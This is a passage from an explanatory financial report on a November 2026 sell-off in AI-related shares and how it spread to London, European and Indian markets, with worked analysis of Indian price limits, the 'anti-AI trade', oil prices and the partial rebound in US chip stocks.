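Oil prices had fallen sharply that week, which Norman and Armstrong attributed to hopes that the Democratic victory would end the conflict in the Middle East sooner. Cheaper fuel helps airlines, and on Friday Lufthansa gained 3.1% and Ryanair 2.8%. Lower oil prices hurt oil companies, which matter more to London because Shell and BP are so large. But neither was among the five biggest losers, so oil cannot have been the main reason for the fall.

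British investors also had domestic news to consider. One of Norman and Armstrong's headlines that morning was about mortgage holders facing a "painful rise" in costs after interest rates rose. Higher mortgage payments leave households with less to spend in shops, which might help explain a 3.2% fall in shares of the clothing retailer Next.

At 13:30 London time the US government reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, compared with the 65,000 economists had expected. Strong hiring helps company sales, but it also made a US interest-rate rise in December more likely. Ralf Umlauf of the German bank Helaba noted that the turmoil in technology shares had lowered expectations of higher rates, and thought the jobs figures might reverse this. European indices still closed above their midday levels, so the report did not set off another wave of selling.

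These other influences make the AI effect difficult to measure. The global sell-off was probably the main cause of the FTSE 100's fall, since the index dropped immediately on Friday morning after the plunges in New York and Asia. But the fall mostly reflected a loss of confidence in shares generally. Dan Coatsworth of the investment platform AJ Bell described the danger as the AI story "moving to a lower gear", a much milder outcome than the collapse that prices in Seoul seemed to imply.

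### What the central banks had warned about

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, had warned in October 2025 of an increased risk of a sharp market correction. It considered the share prices of AI companies stretched and thought markets would be exposed if investors became less optimistic about AI. In December 2025 it also warned that lenders could also take losses if AI shares fell, because companies were expected to borrow much of the money for new data centres.

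The European Central Bank (ECB) gave a similar warning in its November 2025 *Financial Stability Review*. It said that sentiment could change abruptly if AI companies' profits disappointed investors, and it was concerned that investment funds with little cash could be forced to sell assets.

The events of 5 and 6 November fit the first part of these warnings, as AI shares fell abruptly from high prices and European markets followed. The trigger differed from the one in the warnings, since investors were reacting more to elections and possible building restrictions than to poor profits.

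Events matched the central banks' warnings less closely on the damage the banks feared most. Forced sales by European funds should have pushed down the shares that were easiest to sell, but ASML, one of the most heavily traded in Europe, rose. Losses on loans to data-centre developers would take longer to appear, because a borrower can keep paying interest for months after its share price collapses. A 1% fall in the FTSE 100 is therefore weak evidence of whether the Bank of England was right to worry about the debt.

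## Indian companies that supply AI data centres

On Friday 6 November, shares in three Indian suppliers to data centres, Sterlite Technologies, HFCL and MTAR Technologies, each fell 5%, the most that exchange rules allowed that day. Without the limit, they might have fallen much further. Business Today's *India bucks Asian market sell off as 'anti AI trade' gains traction* (2026) reported that India's main indices held up while most of Asia fell.

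Many of India's AI suppliers are smallcaps, companies with a relatively low total share value, and their shares had done extremely well before the sell-off. Seven of the ten best-performing Indian smallcaps of the past year had exposure to the US data-centre boom, according to *Indian Smallcap AI Winners Face Valuation Test as US Enthusiasm Cools* (Lukka and Palande, 2026).

### What the companies sell, and to whom

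A slowdown in US data-centre construction reduces orders for Indian suppliers with American customers. Those that supply data centres in India lose no business at first, but their shares may still fall if investors sell everything connected with AI.

Sterlite and HFCL make optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. AI data centres need a lot of it because their chips constantly exchange data, inside a building and between sites. Lukka and Palande attribute much of the growth in the two companies' order books to deals with hyperscalers, so American demand directly affects both companies. HFCL also builds networks in India for phone companies and the armed forces.

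In mid-September HFCL had orders for fibre cable and connecting equipment worth about ₹190 billion, according to Business Standard's *HFCL, Sterlite Tech, HEG, MTAR Technologies locked in 5% lower circuits* (2026). If all of those orders came from American data centres and 8% of them slipped by a year, in line with Morgan Stanley's estimate of construction delays, HFCL would receive about ₹15 billion late rather than lose it. The bigger danger may be the company's plan to spend ₹18 billion on new fibre and cable capacity. If demand weakens after HFCL has built the factories, it will bear their costs without the sales it expected.

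MTAR makes precision parts for fuel cells, nuclear plants and aircraft. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, and some data centres buy them because a grid connection can take years. MTAR's largest customer has long been Bloom Energy, a Californian fuel-cell maker, so MTAR depends indirectly on American data-centre construction. Its nuclear and defence work also brings in Indian orders unrelated to AI.

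Companies that provide computing power sell mostly to Indian customers. Netweb Technologies builds servers, many of them with Nvidia chips. E2E Networks rents out AI chips over the cloud, which makes it India's closest equivalent to a neocloud such as CoreWeave. ESDS Software also sells cloud and data-centre services. Business Standard's *AI sell-off hits Indian smallcaps* (2026) counts Netweb among the companies exposed to the US boom, but Netweb's main link to the US is as a buyer of chips. If American developers ordered fewer chips, Netweb might even get its own sooner or more cheaply.

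Anant Raj, a property developer, runs two data-centre campuses in India with a combined capacity of 28 megawatts. It aims to have 63 megawatts by March 2027, about a thousandth of the new US capacity that SemiAnalysis expected in 2028. Data centres and related services brought in ₹1.15 billion in the quarter to September, or 17% of the company's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026* (2026). A ban on building in Texas would not stop work on these sites, and it might help them if American companies moved some projects abroad. But a hyperscaler short of cash could cut its spending everywhere.

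Makers of power and cooling equipment are the least dependent on AI. In September the National Stock Exchange's index company launched an index of 48 businesses that support AI (Business Standard, *NSE Indices launches Nifty AI Catalysts Index*, 2026). Its largest members include the grid-equipment maker Hitachi Energy India, the power-plant builder Bharat Heavy Electricals and the cable maker Polycab. Goldman Sachs's own list of AI suppliers included ABB India, Siemens and CG Power. Most of these companies sell mainly to Indian utilities, factories and builders, and a steelworks might buy the same transformer as a data centre.

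The new index also includes Tata Steel and the phone company Bharti Airtel, so it is a loose measure of exposure to the AI buildout. It fell 3.79% in October, when the Nifty 50 gained 1.95% and the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.3%. So even this broad group of suppliers had begun to move with US technology shares before the election.

### The falls of 6 November

By 14:37 on Friday, less than an hour before the close in Mumbai, Sterlite, HFCL and MTAR were at their lower circuits, the lowest prices at which they could trade that day (Business Today, *Sterlite, HFCL, MTAR Technologies shares hit lower circuits of 5% each*, 2026). Other AI-linked shares also fell.

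HFCL, MTAR Technologies and Sterlite Tech hit their lower limits for the second time that week. The first time was on Monday 2 November, according to Business Standard's *HFCL, MTAR Technologies, Sterlite Tech shares hit 5% lower circuits* (2026). A share at its 5% lower limit trades at 0.95 times its previous close, so dividing the limit price by 0.95 gives that close.

| Company | Close, 30 October | Early afternoon, 2 November | Close, 5 November | Afternoon, 6 November | Change since 30 October |
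|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterlite | ₹827.6 | ₹786.25 | ₹757.0 | ₹719.15 | -13.1% |
| HFCL | ₹231.3 | ₹219.75 | ₹221.0 | ₹209.95 | -9.2% |
| MTAR | ₹6,837 | ₹6,495.35 | ₹5,737 | ₹5,449.75 | -20.3% |

All three shares fell 5% on Friday, but their losses over the week were very different. MTAR lost about 20%, close to the maximum possible loss of 22.6% over five sessions. HFCL lost less than half as much. Its price barely changed between Monday afternoon and Thursday's close, even though chip shares in Tokyo and Taipei were falling sharply.

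MTAR's own forecast may also have disappointed investors. The company had repeated that it expected revenue to grow 80% in the financial year to March 2027, but its shares had nearly tripled since the start of the year, and some investors had probably hoped for a higher forecast.

### Why a 5% limit hides part of a fall

Indian exchanges set a daily price band for most shares, usually 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% either side of the previous close. When a share reaches the bottom of its band, trading can continue at that price, unlike in a market-wide halt, but investors cannot place orders below it. If nobody wants to buy at that price, sell orders wait in a queue until a buyer appears or the day ends.

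On 16 September, Sterlite, HFCL, MTAR and HEG, which makes graphite electrodes for steel furnaces, were all at their 5% limits, and Business Standard reported that there were no buyers. HFCL was quoted at ₹210.75 that morning, but shareholders could not count on selling at that price.

The exchanges had also moved the four shares into the "trade-to-trade" segment, where buyers must take delivery and cannot sell the same day. This keeps out day traders, whose speculation can push prices up very quickly, but it can also leave fewer buyers when prices fall.

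If bad news overnight convinces investors that a ₹100 share is now worth ₹85, the price takes four sessions to fall that far under a 5% daily limit.

| Session | Lowest price allowed | Closing price | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ₹95.00 | ₹95.00 | 5.0% |
| 2 | ₹90.25 | ₹90.25 | 9.75% |
| 3 | ₹85.74 | ₹85.74 | 14.3% |
| 4 | ₹81.45 | ₹85.00 | 15.0% |

After three sessions the price is 0.95³, or 0.857, times where it started, which is still slightly too high. The last step is small, but it needs a fourth day. In general, a fall of a fraction x takes this many sessions, rounded up:

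sessions = ln(1 - x) / ln(0.95)

By this formula, AMD's 17.3% loss in New York on 5 November would have taken four sessions under the Indian limit, and SK Hynix's 10.44% loss in Seoul on 6 November would have taken three. HEG's shares did fall this way in September. On 16 September they were at their lower circuit for the fourth day in a row, and Business Standard put the total loss at 19%, close to the 18.5% that four falls of 5% produce.

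The 5% falls in India on 6 November are therefore not comparable with that day's falls in Seoul or Tokyo. A better comparison is with the Japanese industry group that includes cable makers, which lost 14.2% over Thursday and Friday. Sterlite lost about as much, 13.1%, but over a longer period, from 30 October to 6 November. This suggests that the limit did more to spread out the fall in Sterlite's shares than to prevent it.

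It is hard to tell how much further prices would have fallen by Friday afternoon without the limit. HFCL fell by the limit on Monday but did not keep dropping, so there cannot have been many sellers left. MTAR lost more in that week alone than the 17% it lost in the whole month to 18 November, so most of its fall had probably happened by the 6th.

Supporters of price limits make the same case as supporters of market-wide halts, but a limit on a single share can spread a fall to companies that had nothing to do with the bad news. A buyer who expects another 5% fall tomorrow has good reason to wait, which lengthens the queue of sellers. Investors who have borrowed and need cash cannot sell the stuck shares, so they may sell others instead.

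Shares with futures and options, including those of the large companies in the Nifty 50, have no fixed daily price band, although the exchanges restrict orders too far from recent prices. Price limits therefore do not explain why India's main indices were calm on 6 November.

### How closely the shares followed the Nasdaq

Lukka and Palande reported that India's AI-linked smallcaps had become increasingly correlated with the Nasdaq Composite. This is weaker evidence of a closer link than it seems, because US shares were swinging widely in October and November, and such swings are enough to raise the correlation by themselves, a bias that Forbes and Rigobon described.

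Two features of the Indian market, by contrast, make the link look weaker than it is. Mumbai closes more than four hours before New York opens, so comparing same-day returns pairs Indian prices with US trading that has not yet happened. The 5% limit also spreads the response to a single US fall over several days. Using weekly returns would largely avoid both problems.

The events of 2 November are more persuasive. On the previous Friday the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 3%, its steepest daily fall since June. On Monday E2E fell by its 5% limit for a second session running, ESDS lost more than 3% and Black Box, which installs technology in offices and data centres, lost more than 1%, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Fall Up To 5% As Nasdaq Sell-Off Hits E2E Networks*. Sterlite, HFCL and MTAR also fell by their limits. The Sensex was up 1.1% at midday, so investors were selling AI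 suppliers after a bad day for AI shares in New York, rather than selling Indian shares in general.

The falls came the day before Americans voted, but The Free Press Journal attributed them to doubts about whether AI spending would pay off and concern about how much of it relied on debt.

Investors that Monday seem to have sold the shares best known as bets on AI, without much regard for where the companies' customers were. E2E, which rents computing power mainly to Indian customers, fell as far as the rules allowed. Black Box fell least, although it earns most of its revenue in North America. Lost American orders therefore poorly explain the pattern of losses.

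A longer test uses Business Standard's figures for the month to 18 November, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 7.5%. The third column below, calculated from the other two, shows each share's gain in the eleven months before that month.

| Company | Main business | Gain in the first 11 months | Change in the last month | Change over the whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFCL | Optical fibre, telecom equipment | +265% | -29% | +159% |
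| Sterlite | Optical fibre | +696% | -27% | +481% |
| E2E Networks | Rented computing power | +158% | -24% | +96% |
| MTAR | Precision parts | +177% | -17% | +130% |
| Welspun Corp | Steel pipes | +188% | -15% | +145% |
| Netweb | Servers | +45% | -11% | +29% |
| Aditya Infotech | Security cameras | +133% | About 0% | +133% |
| Sansera Engineering | Vehicle and aircraft parts | +163% | +13% | +197% |
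| Acutaas Chemicals | Chemicals for drugs and electronics | +89% | +22.5% | +132% |

The two fibre makers, which sell directly to hyperscalers, fell most, nearly four times as far as the Nasdaq. That fits the idea that American customers were the main danger, but E2E's fall does not, since its shares lost almost as much as Sterlite's. Debt may partly explain E2E's fall. Its business of buying expensive chips and renting them out closely resembles CoreWeave's, and investors had grown wary of any company with that model.

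Profit-taking is another explanation. Sterlite and HFCL had risen the most, so their shareholders had the largest gains to protect. But Sansera had gained slightly more than E2E in the first eleven months and then kept rising.

The three companies that did not move in tandem with the Nasdaq, a third of the group, have the weakest links to data centres. Sansera is best known for engine parts for cars and motorcycles, Acutaas sells much of its output to drug companies, and Aditya Infotech sells cameras to Indian homes and shops. Investors probably never thought of them mainly as AI suppliers, or had stopped doing so, although Business Standard lists all three among the beneficiaries of the US boom and describes the whole group as moving with the Nasdaq.

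Someone who had put ₹100 into Sterlite in November 2025 would have had about ₹796 in mid-October and ₹581 on 18 November, a loss of less than a third of their profit. Investors who bought in mid-October had lost 27% by then and were the most likely to panic.

### Did profits justify the prices?

Goldman Sachs had made the case for these shares in September. It identified 42 Indian "AI enablers" in power, data centres and semiconductors and found that they had gained 60% in 2026 while the Nifty 50 had lost 12%. It argued that profits had driven the rise. Business Standard's *India's 'anti-AI' tag challenged as 42 AI enablers surge 60%* (2026) reports that the group had returned 53% since the start of 2025, with earnings growth adding 65 percentage points and lower valuations subtracting 12.

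A valuation here means a share's price divided by the company's profit per share. If a share costs ₹100 and the company earns ₹5 a share, the valuation is 20. If profit then rises 65% to ₹8.25 a share and the price rises 53% to ₹153, the valuation falls to about 18.5, even though the share costs more. In a bubble, one would expect valuations to rise because prices grow faster than profits.

This argument is good for the group as a whole but poor for the companies whose shares rose most. By 2 November Sterlite's shares had risen 664% since the start of the year, so its profit would have had to grow more than sevenfold to keep its price-to-earnings ratio unchanged. Goldman's list also included Bharti Airtel, which earns most of its money from phone users, and the construction company Larsen & Toubro, which earns most of its money from ordinary building projects, so growth in their profits does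 not show that AI is profitable.

Goldman acknowledged part of this problem. Indian companies publish few figures on how much they earn from AI, so its analysts relied partly on what managers had said in calls with investors (Business Today's *Waaree, Netweb, Tata Power, Sterlite Tech among 42 stocks* (2026)). Managers have good reason to mention AI when investors reward it.

Sterlite's shares rose another 25% in the three weeks after 16 September, from ₹812.25 to ₹1,019. The company's profits cannot have improved that much in that time. By 2 November the price was back below its mid-September level, so the first part of the fall did little more than reverse a late rise driven by enthusiasm.

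Demand from the largest customers had not weakened by then. EconoTimes reported on 11 November that Alphabet still planned to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and expected to spend significantly more in 2027. Lukka and Palande reported analysts' advice to judge each company by how long its earnings growth could last, and noted that raw materials were getting more expensive. A fibre maker with a full order book can still disappoint investors if glass and plastic cost more than it expected when it agreed its prices.

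### From September to late November

Before the falls of early November, shares in Netweb, E2E, Black Box and Anant Raj had already dropped on 15 September as investors worried that AI development might slow, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI Stock Crash* (2026). Shares in the fibre makers fell to their lower price limits the next day. Sterlite then recovered and reached its October peak within three weeks, which may have led investors to expect a quick rebound.

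Sterlite had no such recovery in November. After the Nasdaq fell more than 5% on Friday 20 November, shares in E2E, ESDS and Netweb fell by as much as 5% on Monday 23 November, as Moneycontrol Hindi reported that day. Investors were again treating these companies as part of a single worldwide bet on AI. American building permits are very unlikely to have been the direct reason for the falls, because the companies sell computing mainly within India.

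By 26 November, Sterlite's shares had fallen 41% from their 7 October close, according to Business Today's *AI theme stocks* (2026), which attributed the fall to the global sell-off and heavy profit-taking. That implies a price of about ₹601, about 16% below the 6 November limit price. The shares were still worth nearly six times their price at the start of the year.

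## Why India's main share indices barely moved

India's two main share indices barely moved in early trading on Friday 6 November, then rose. The Sensex, which covers 30 large companies, closed at 81,028.02 and the Nifty 50 at 25,030.35. Each gained about 2% on a day when the main indices in Seoul and Tokyo lost about 6%.

| Time in Mumbai | Sensex | Change | Nifty 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
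| Thursday's close | 79,310.01 | | 24,536.60 | |
| Friday's opening | 79,413.66 | +0.13% | 24,538.20 | +0.01% |
| Early trading | 79,460.30 | +0.19% | 24,516.10 | -0.08% |
| Mid-morning | 79,760.10 | +0.57% | 24,612.85 | +0.31% |
| Close | 81,028.02 | +2.17% | 25,030.35 | +2.01% |

The opening and mid-morning levels come from Firoz's *Indian stocks rise despite Wall Street's AI-led sell-off* (2026), the early levels from Business Today's *Nifty, Sensex escape Wall Street, Asia rout* (2026), and the closing levels from Daily Pioneer's *Sensex jumps 1,718 points, Nifty reclaims 25,000* (2026). Traders had expected worse, with Nifty futures, which trade while Mumbai's exchanges are shut, down more than 170 points, or 0.7%, before the opening, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Stock Market Live Update* (2026).

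The Indian market as a whole barely moved because only large companies did well. Only four of the Nifty's 50 members fell, but the Nifty Smallcap 250 index lost 0.85% (Business Standard's *Street basks in Diwali glow* (2026)). The total value of companies listed on Mumbai's BSE exchange rose just 0.3%, from ₹501.6 trillion to ₹503.1 trillion (Business Today's *Diwali cheer on D St! Nifty reclaims 25,000* (2026)). The Nifty's members were worth ₹200.8 trillion at the close, so a 2% rise added about ₹4 trillion. The thousands of other companies must therefore have lost about ₹2.5 trillion, or 0.8%.

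Over the week the Nifty gained 8.58% and the Sensex 8.82%, their best week since February 2021. Three-quarters of the Nifty's gain came before New York opened on Thursday, so most of the rally cannot have been a response to that day's crash. But AI shares had been weak since mid-October, and investors could have been moving money to India for weeks.

### What a lack of AI companies explains

Many commentators credited the anti-AI trade, in which investors move into shares with little exposure to AI. Nithin Kamath, who runs Zerodha, one of India's largest brokers, told Business Today that "we definitely have an 'anti-AI trade' benefit". He thought Indian markets were less volatile because they had no AI companies.

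Banks, carmakers and consumer companies dominate the Nifty, and it has no equivalent of Samsung or TSMC. That can explain why India avoided a fall of 6%, but not why it rose 2%. Australia's ASX 200 and London's FTSE 100 also contain few AI companies, yet at midday on Friday, before New York opened, they were down 1.0% and 2.2%. India did three to four percentage points better than either. Kamath's point about volatility also fits poorly with a week in which the Nifty gained more points than in any other week in its history (Khan, 2026, *Sensex, Nifty log biggest weekly gains in years*).

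In August, *Is India Asia's ultimate 'anti-AI' trade?* (Raychaudhuri, 2026) had already described India as a supposed "AI loser" that was becoming an unlikely haven. Investors then sold Indian shares heavily for most of the next three months because of the war in West Asia and its effect on energy prices, so a lack of AI companies did not protect the market from other kinds of bad news. However, the anti-AI trade should only help India when US technology shares fall, and they were still climbing until early October. The Nasdaq Composite fell in October, and India beat the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, excluding Japan, by seven percentage points, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in *Global sell-off in AI stocks over ROI concerns* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

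### Why software companies gained from doubts about AI

Shares in India's large technology companies rose on Friday, and the Nifty IT index was up more than 1% that morning (Business Today, *Global AI selloff*, 2026). Companies in the index, such as Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro, write and maintain software for other companies, most of them American or European, and have traditionally charged for their employees' time. If AI can write and test the same code, clients need fewer of those hours, so investors had lowered their valuations of these companies. When investors began to doubt that AI would deliver what its makers promised, that danger seemed smaller and the shares recovered.

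Nifty IT gained 18.06% in October, EconoTimes reported. Goldman Sachs found that software-services shares beat the Nifty by 14 percentage points that month, while its Indian "AI enablers" lagged the index by six points. The enablers had beaten the index by 76 points in the first nine months of the year.

If this explanation is right, Indian software shares should also fall when confidence in AI returns. They fell on 18 November, after Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion (Business Today, *Infosys, Wipro, other IT stocks fall*, 2026). Moneycontrol Hindi's *IT Stocks* (2026) and *IT Stock* (2026) describe two more days that fit the explanation, one when Indian software shares rose and one when they fell.

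| Date | AI shares or news abroad | Indian software shares |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November | Shares falling | Nifty IT up more than 1% in the morning |
| 18 November | Nvidia's results ease worries | Infosys, Wipro and others down |
| 20 November | Shares falling | Nifty IT up more than 1% in the morning |
| 1 December | Shares recovering | Nifty IT down more than 1% |

The pattern held on all four days, which is suggestive, but journalists are more likely to write about days that fit the story. The rise on 6 November is slightly stronger evidence because the rupee was strengthening that week, and a stronger rupee cuts the profits of companies that earn dollars.

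Investors may have moved share prices in the right direction for the wrong reason. The AI models that write code already run on existing data centres, which a ban on new ones in Texas would not shut down. A construction slowdown might keep computing power scarce and expensive, which would give the software companies some extra time, but it would not bring back work that clients have already handed to AI. Doubts about whether AI companies can earn a return on their spending help even less, because a model can be a bad investment for its owner and still be a cheap substitute for a programmer in Bengaluru.

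The Indian broker Anand Rathi made a different case for the same shares, arguing that software-services companies would earn money by fitting AI into their clients' systems without having to pay for data centres themselves. This argument depends on AI succeeding, so it is hard to reconcile with the relief over AI's troubles. Infosys's figures partly support it. AI brought in 10.5% of the company's revenue in the quarter to September, or about $540 million, up 29% from the previous quarter. That was an increase of about $120 million, so unless total revenue rose by at least 2.4% over the same period, revenue from the rest of the business fell.

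Software shares contributed little to the Nifty's rise on 6 November. If software companies made up a tenth of the index, a 1% gain in their shares would have added 0.1 percentage points. Banks contributed far more. ICICI Bank rose 4.75%, which would account for a fifth of the index's gain that day if the bank had a 9% weight.

### Cheaper oil

India imports nearly nine-tenths of its crude oil, so a lower price reduces its import bill, inflation and most companies' costs. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell by more than 12% that week, according to IANS's *Nifty, Sensex post strongest weekly gains in over a year* (2026). Business Standard gives a larger figure, nearly 18%, because it measures the fall from the high of almost $118 a barrel on 30 October.

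The US election was one reason for the fall in oil. An analyst told IANS that "Washington supplied the spark" for the Indian rally, because the Democrats' victory revived hopes of calmer relations with Iran and a softer line on tariffs. The result that frightened investors in AI shares was therefore good for Indian shares. Investors in India were reacting to the election itself, mostly to what it meant for Iran and tariffs, and not just to the fall in New York.

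Friday's trading fits this account. In the morning, Brent was up 2% at $100.30, the rupee opened lower and shares were flat. Brent then fell to $96.82, the rupee recovered, and the Nifty made 85% of its gain after mid-morning. Foreign buying could have lifted both shares and the rupee even if oil had not fallen, so the timing supports this account but does not prove it.

The size of the rally is harder to explain by savings on oil imports alone. India imports roughly five million barrels a day. A price drop of $13 a barrel saves it about $65 million a day, or $24 billion a year if the lower price lasts. Indian shares gained about ₹28 trillion ($295 billion) in the week, equal to about twelve years of those savings. Cheaper oil must also have helped indirectly, for instance by making lower interest rates more likely. The yield on India's ten-year government bond fell by 0.23 percentage points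 over the week, its steepest weekly drop since 2019.

Japan and South Korea also import nearly all their oil, yet their share prices crashed. The benefit of cheap oil evidently did not make up for the losses in markets with so many chipmakers.

October helps to separate the effects of AI doubts and oil prices, because AI shares fell that month while oil stayed expensive. The Nifty gained 1.95%. If software companies made up a tenth of the index, their 18% rise contributed about 1.8 percentage points, so the other companies hardly gained at all. When oil fell in early November, banks and carmakers rose as well. Doubts about AI seem to have lifted software shares, while expensive oil seems to have held back the rest of the market.

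Some of the better news was domestic. The carmaker Mahindra & Mahindra, Friday's biggest gainer, had reported a 25% rise in quarterly profit on Thursday. IANS also mentioned strong car sales in October and healthy tax receipts. Both indices were still just below their levels of 28 February, when the war in West Asia began, so the rally looks more like the end of a long slump than sudden enthusiasm for India.

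### Who bought and who sold

Firoz's report on Friday morning credited domestic buying as well as foreign money. The week's figures show only the foreign part.

| Net purchases | Foreign investors | Domestic institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 6 November | +₹137 billion | -₹60 billion |
| Whole week | +₹460 billion | -₹242 billion |

Foreign investors bought about $4.9 billion of shares in the week, which Business Standard called a record. Domestic institutions, such as mutual funds and insurers, sold more on a net basis than in any previous week. Individuals and other investors must have sold the remaining amount, about ₹218 billion.

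On Friday foreigners withdrew roughly $2 billion from Kospi shares and put about $1.5 billion into Indian ones. If losses in New York had forced global funds to raise cash everywhere, they would probably have sold Indian shares too. These totals don't show whether the same money moved from Korea to India, but the anti-AI trade would produce this pattern. The foreign buying also helps explain why smallcaps missed the rally, since large foreign funds mostly buy shares they can trade in bulk.

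Foreign buying of Indian shares helped the rupee, because foreigners need rupees to buy them. Cheaper oil helped too, because importers needed fewer dollars to pay for it. The rupee rose for six sessions in a row and reached 93.91 to the dollar on Friday, its strongest in six months. Including the rupee's rise from Thursday's close of 94.41, a foreign investor who held the Nifty on Friday gained about 2.6% in dollars.

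Part of the buying came from investors closing bets against India. An investor who expects the Nifty to fall can sell a futures contract and profit by buying it back later at a lower price. If the index rises instead, they may buy it back quickly to limit the loss, which is called short-covering. Nifty futures rose 8.4% over the week while the number of outstanding contracts dropped 17.6%, and foreign investors closed more than 103,000 of them. Short-covering can make a rally very steep, but it stops once the bets are closed.

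### How long the advantage lasted

India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, said that foreign institutions were attracted to India as a "non-AI play", and that a correction in AI shares and cheaper oil would both help the country (Bloomberg's *India to Benefit From Unwinding of AI Trade* (2026)). Government officials have an incentive to be optimistic about their own markets, but some outsiders agreed. Carlos Casanova of the Swiss bank Union Bancaire Privée expected foreign investors to return after two years away. Cameron Systermans of the consultancy Marsh was more cautious, saying it was "unclear how long this rotation trade will sustain" (IANS's *India emerges as main beneficiary of market rotation away from AI-themed stock* (2026)).

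The indices kept most of their gains and then added to them. They fell on Friday 13 November after rising for three days, but by much less than they had gained the week before. Moneycontrol Hindi reported mixed signals from foreign markets that day. Business Today's *Sensex, Nifty extend gains for second session; Nifty Bank hits record high* (2026) covers the recovery. The last row below is derived from the monthly gains in Business Today's *Markets Next Week* (2026).

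| Close | Sensex | Nifty 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November | 81,028.02 | 25,030.35 |
| 12 November | 81,911.01 | 25,299.35 |
| 13 November | 81,592.45 | 25,144.30 |
| 17 November | 82,532.19 | 25,387.40 |
| 20 November | About 83,920 | About 25,800 |

By 20 November the Sensex had gained 12.71% in the month, while the Kospi had lost 15.02%. Taiwan's market fell more than 6% that Friday, but the Indian indices closed at nine-month highs, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's market report of 21 November. Oil prices also kept falling, with Brent at about $92 on the 23rd, so the later gains do not show that the anti-AI trade alone could have lifted Indian shares.

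India may have been catching up from a low base after missing much of the AI boom. By mid-November the MSCI India index, which many foreign funds follow, had risen 11% from its October low but was still slightly down for the year. Investors who moved money into India because AI shares were falling might also withdraw it when those shares recovered.

India would be in more danger if US shares kept falling than if they recovered quickly. If American savers withdrew their money, global funds might have to sell Indian shares along with their other holdings. American companies short of cash would also spend less on software, which would hurt the companies that had gained from doubts about AI. Three weeks of record foreign buying are weak evidence about that risk. Much would depend on India's own funds, which have often bought when foreigners sold. After their record sales in early November, they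 had more cash to do so again.

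## The partial rebound in chip stocks and what followed

US chip stocks rose on Friday 6 November but recovered less than a third of the previous day's losses. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained 4.2%, the Nasdaq Composite 1.1% and the S&P 500 0.3%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 0.5%. The recovery continued into the following week, but a second crash and a second recovery followed. On 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite closed 0.5% below its 5 November level.

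### How much of the loss came back

A percentage rise after a fall applies to a lower price, so it recovers less than it seems to. Suppose the chip index stood at 100 on Wednesday 4 November. Thursday's fall of 12.3% took it to 87.7. Friday's 4.2% gain was worth only 3.7 points, which left the index at 91.4, or 8.6% below Wednesday's level. It had regained 3.7 of the 12.3 points it lost, about 30%, and would have needed a rise of 14% to regain them all. For a fall of a fraction f followed by a rise of a fraction g, the formula is:

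share of the loss recovered = g(1 - f) / f

The table shows the same calculation for other indices and shares. The gains in the chip index and AMD come from Yicai's *科技股反攻！* (2026), most of the others from AsiaOne, and Micron's loss on Thursday from Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026).

| Index or company | 5 November | 6 November | Compared with 4 November | Share of loss recovered |
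|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | -12.3% | +4.2% | -8.6% | 30% |
| CoreWeave | -9.8% | +6.3% | -4.1% | 58% |
| AMD | -17.3% | +11.0% | -8.2% | 53% |
| Nvidia | -9.3% | +2.8% | -6.7% | 27% |
| Micron | About -17% | +5.1% | About -13% | About 25% |
| Nasdaq Composite | -5.5% | +1.1% | -4.5% | 19% |
| S&P 500 | -4.4% | +0.3% | -4.1% | 7% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | -3.4% | -0.5% | -3.8% | None |

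Nvidia had also fallen 3.2% on Wednesday. Measured from Tuesday's close, before the election results, it had recovered only a fifth of its loss.

Outside AI, the market did not really recover on Friday. More companies in the S&P 500 fell than rose, and the index gained only because some of its largest members did well. If Nvidia made up 7% of the index, its rise alone supplied about 0.2 percentage points of the index's 0.3-point gain. Stuart Clark, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Quilter, told Yicai that a few technology companies make up so much of US indices that weakness in them quickly becomes a large fall in the whole market.

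The Nasdaq Composite fell 3.4% over the week and ended it still in a correction, 10.9% below its October record. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% and ended only 5.7% below its own record.

### Why chip stocks rose

Yicai credited the rebound to bargain hunters, who bought after Thursday's fall had pushed the Nasdaq Composite into a correction. Keith Lerner of Truist had called the week's swings a knee-jerk reaction and thought they might have given long-term investors a chance to buy. If bargain hunting was the main reason for the rebound, the shares that fell furthest should have risen most. AMD fits this well, but Micron fell about as far as AMD and rose less than half as much.

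Bargain hunting also does not explain why the shares looked cheap on Friday and not on Thursday, when nothing had changed in Texas overnight. Investors who had to sell to meet margin calls may have mostly finished, and others may have had a day to work out how little construction a pause would delay. Gerry Sparrow, who runs Sparrow Capital Management, told Reuters that "most of the disruption of the AI buildout will not probably occur". He blamed the volatility on uncertainty about the change of government.

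The hyperscalers' share prices support the idea that investors had become less afraid of a construction slowdown. When that fear first took hold on Wednesday, suppliers fell while Amazon and Microsoft rose. The opposite happened on Friday. Amazon's and Microsoft's moves were small, but a general improvement in mood should have lifted their shares on Friday too.

Company news explains less of the rebound. IREN, which runs data centres for AI, rose 20% after reporting better results than analysts expected and announcing two new contracts. That probably reversed all of the previous day's loss. But the results covered a quarter that ended well before the election, so investors could not learn from them whether governors would issue permits.

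Lam Research's $25 billion share buyback, which lifted the company's shares 8.2%, does not explain the rebound much better. A buyback leaves fewer shares to divide the profits among and suggests that managers think the price is low, but it does not bring in orders. Even if Lam made up 5% of the chip index, its gain would have added only 0.4 percentage points to the index's 4.2% rise.

A similar announcement did not help Dell's shares. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* (2026) reports that the server maker's shares fell 7.2% before the New York opening on 25 November, although it had just approved an extra $25 billion of buybacks and raised its annual forecasts for the third time that year. Lam's buyback probably helped on 6 November because investors already wanted to buy.

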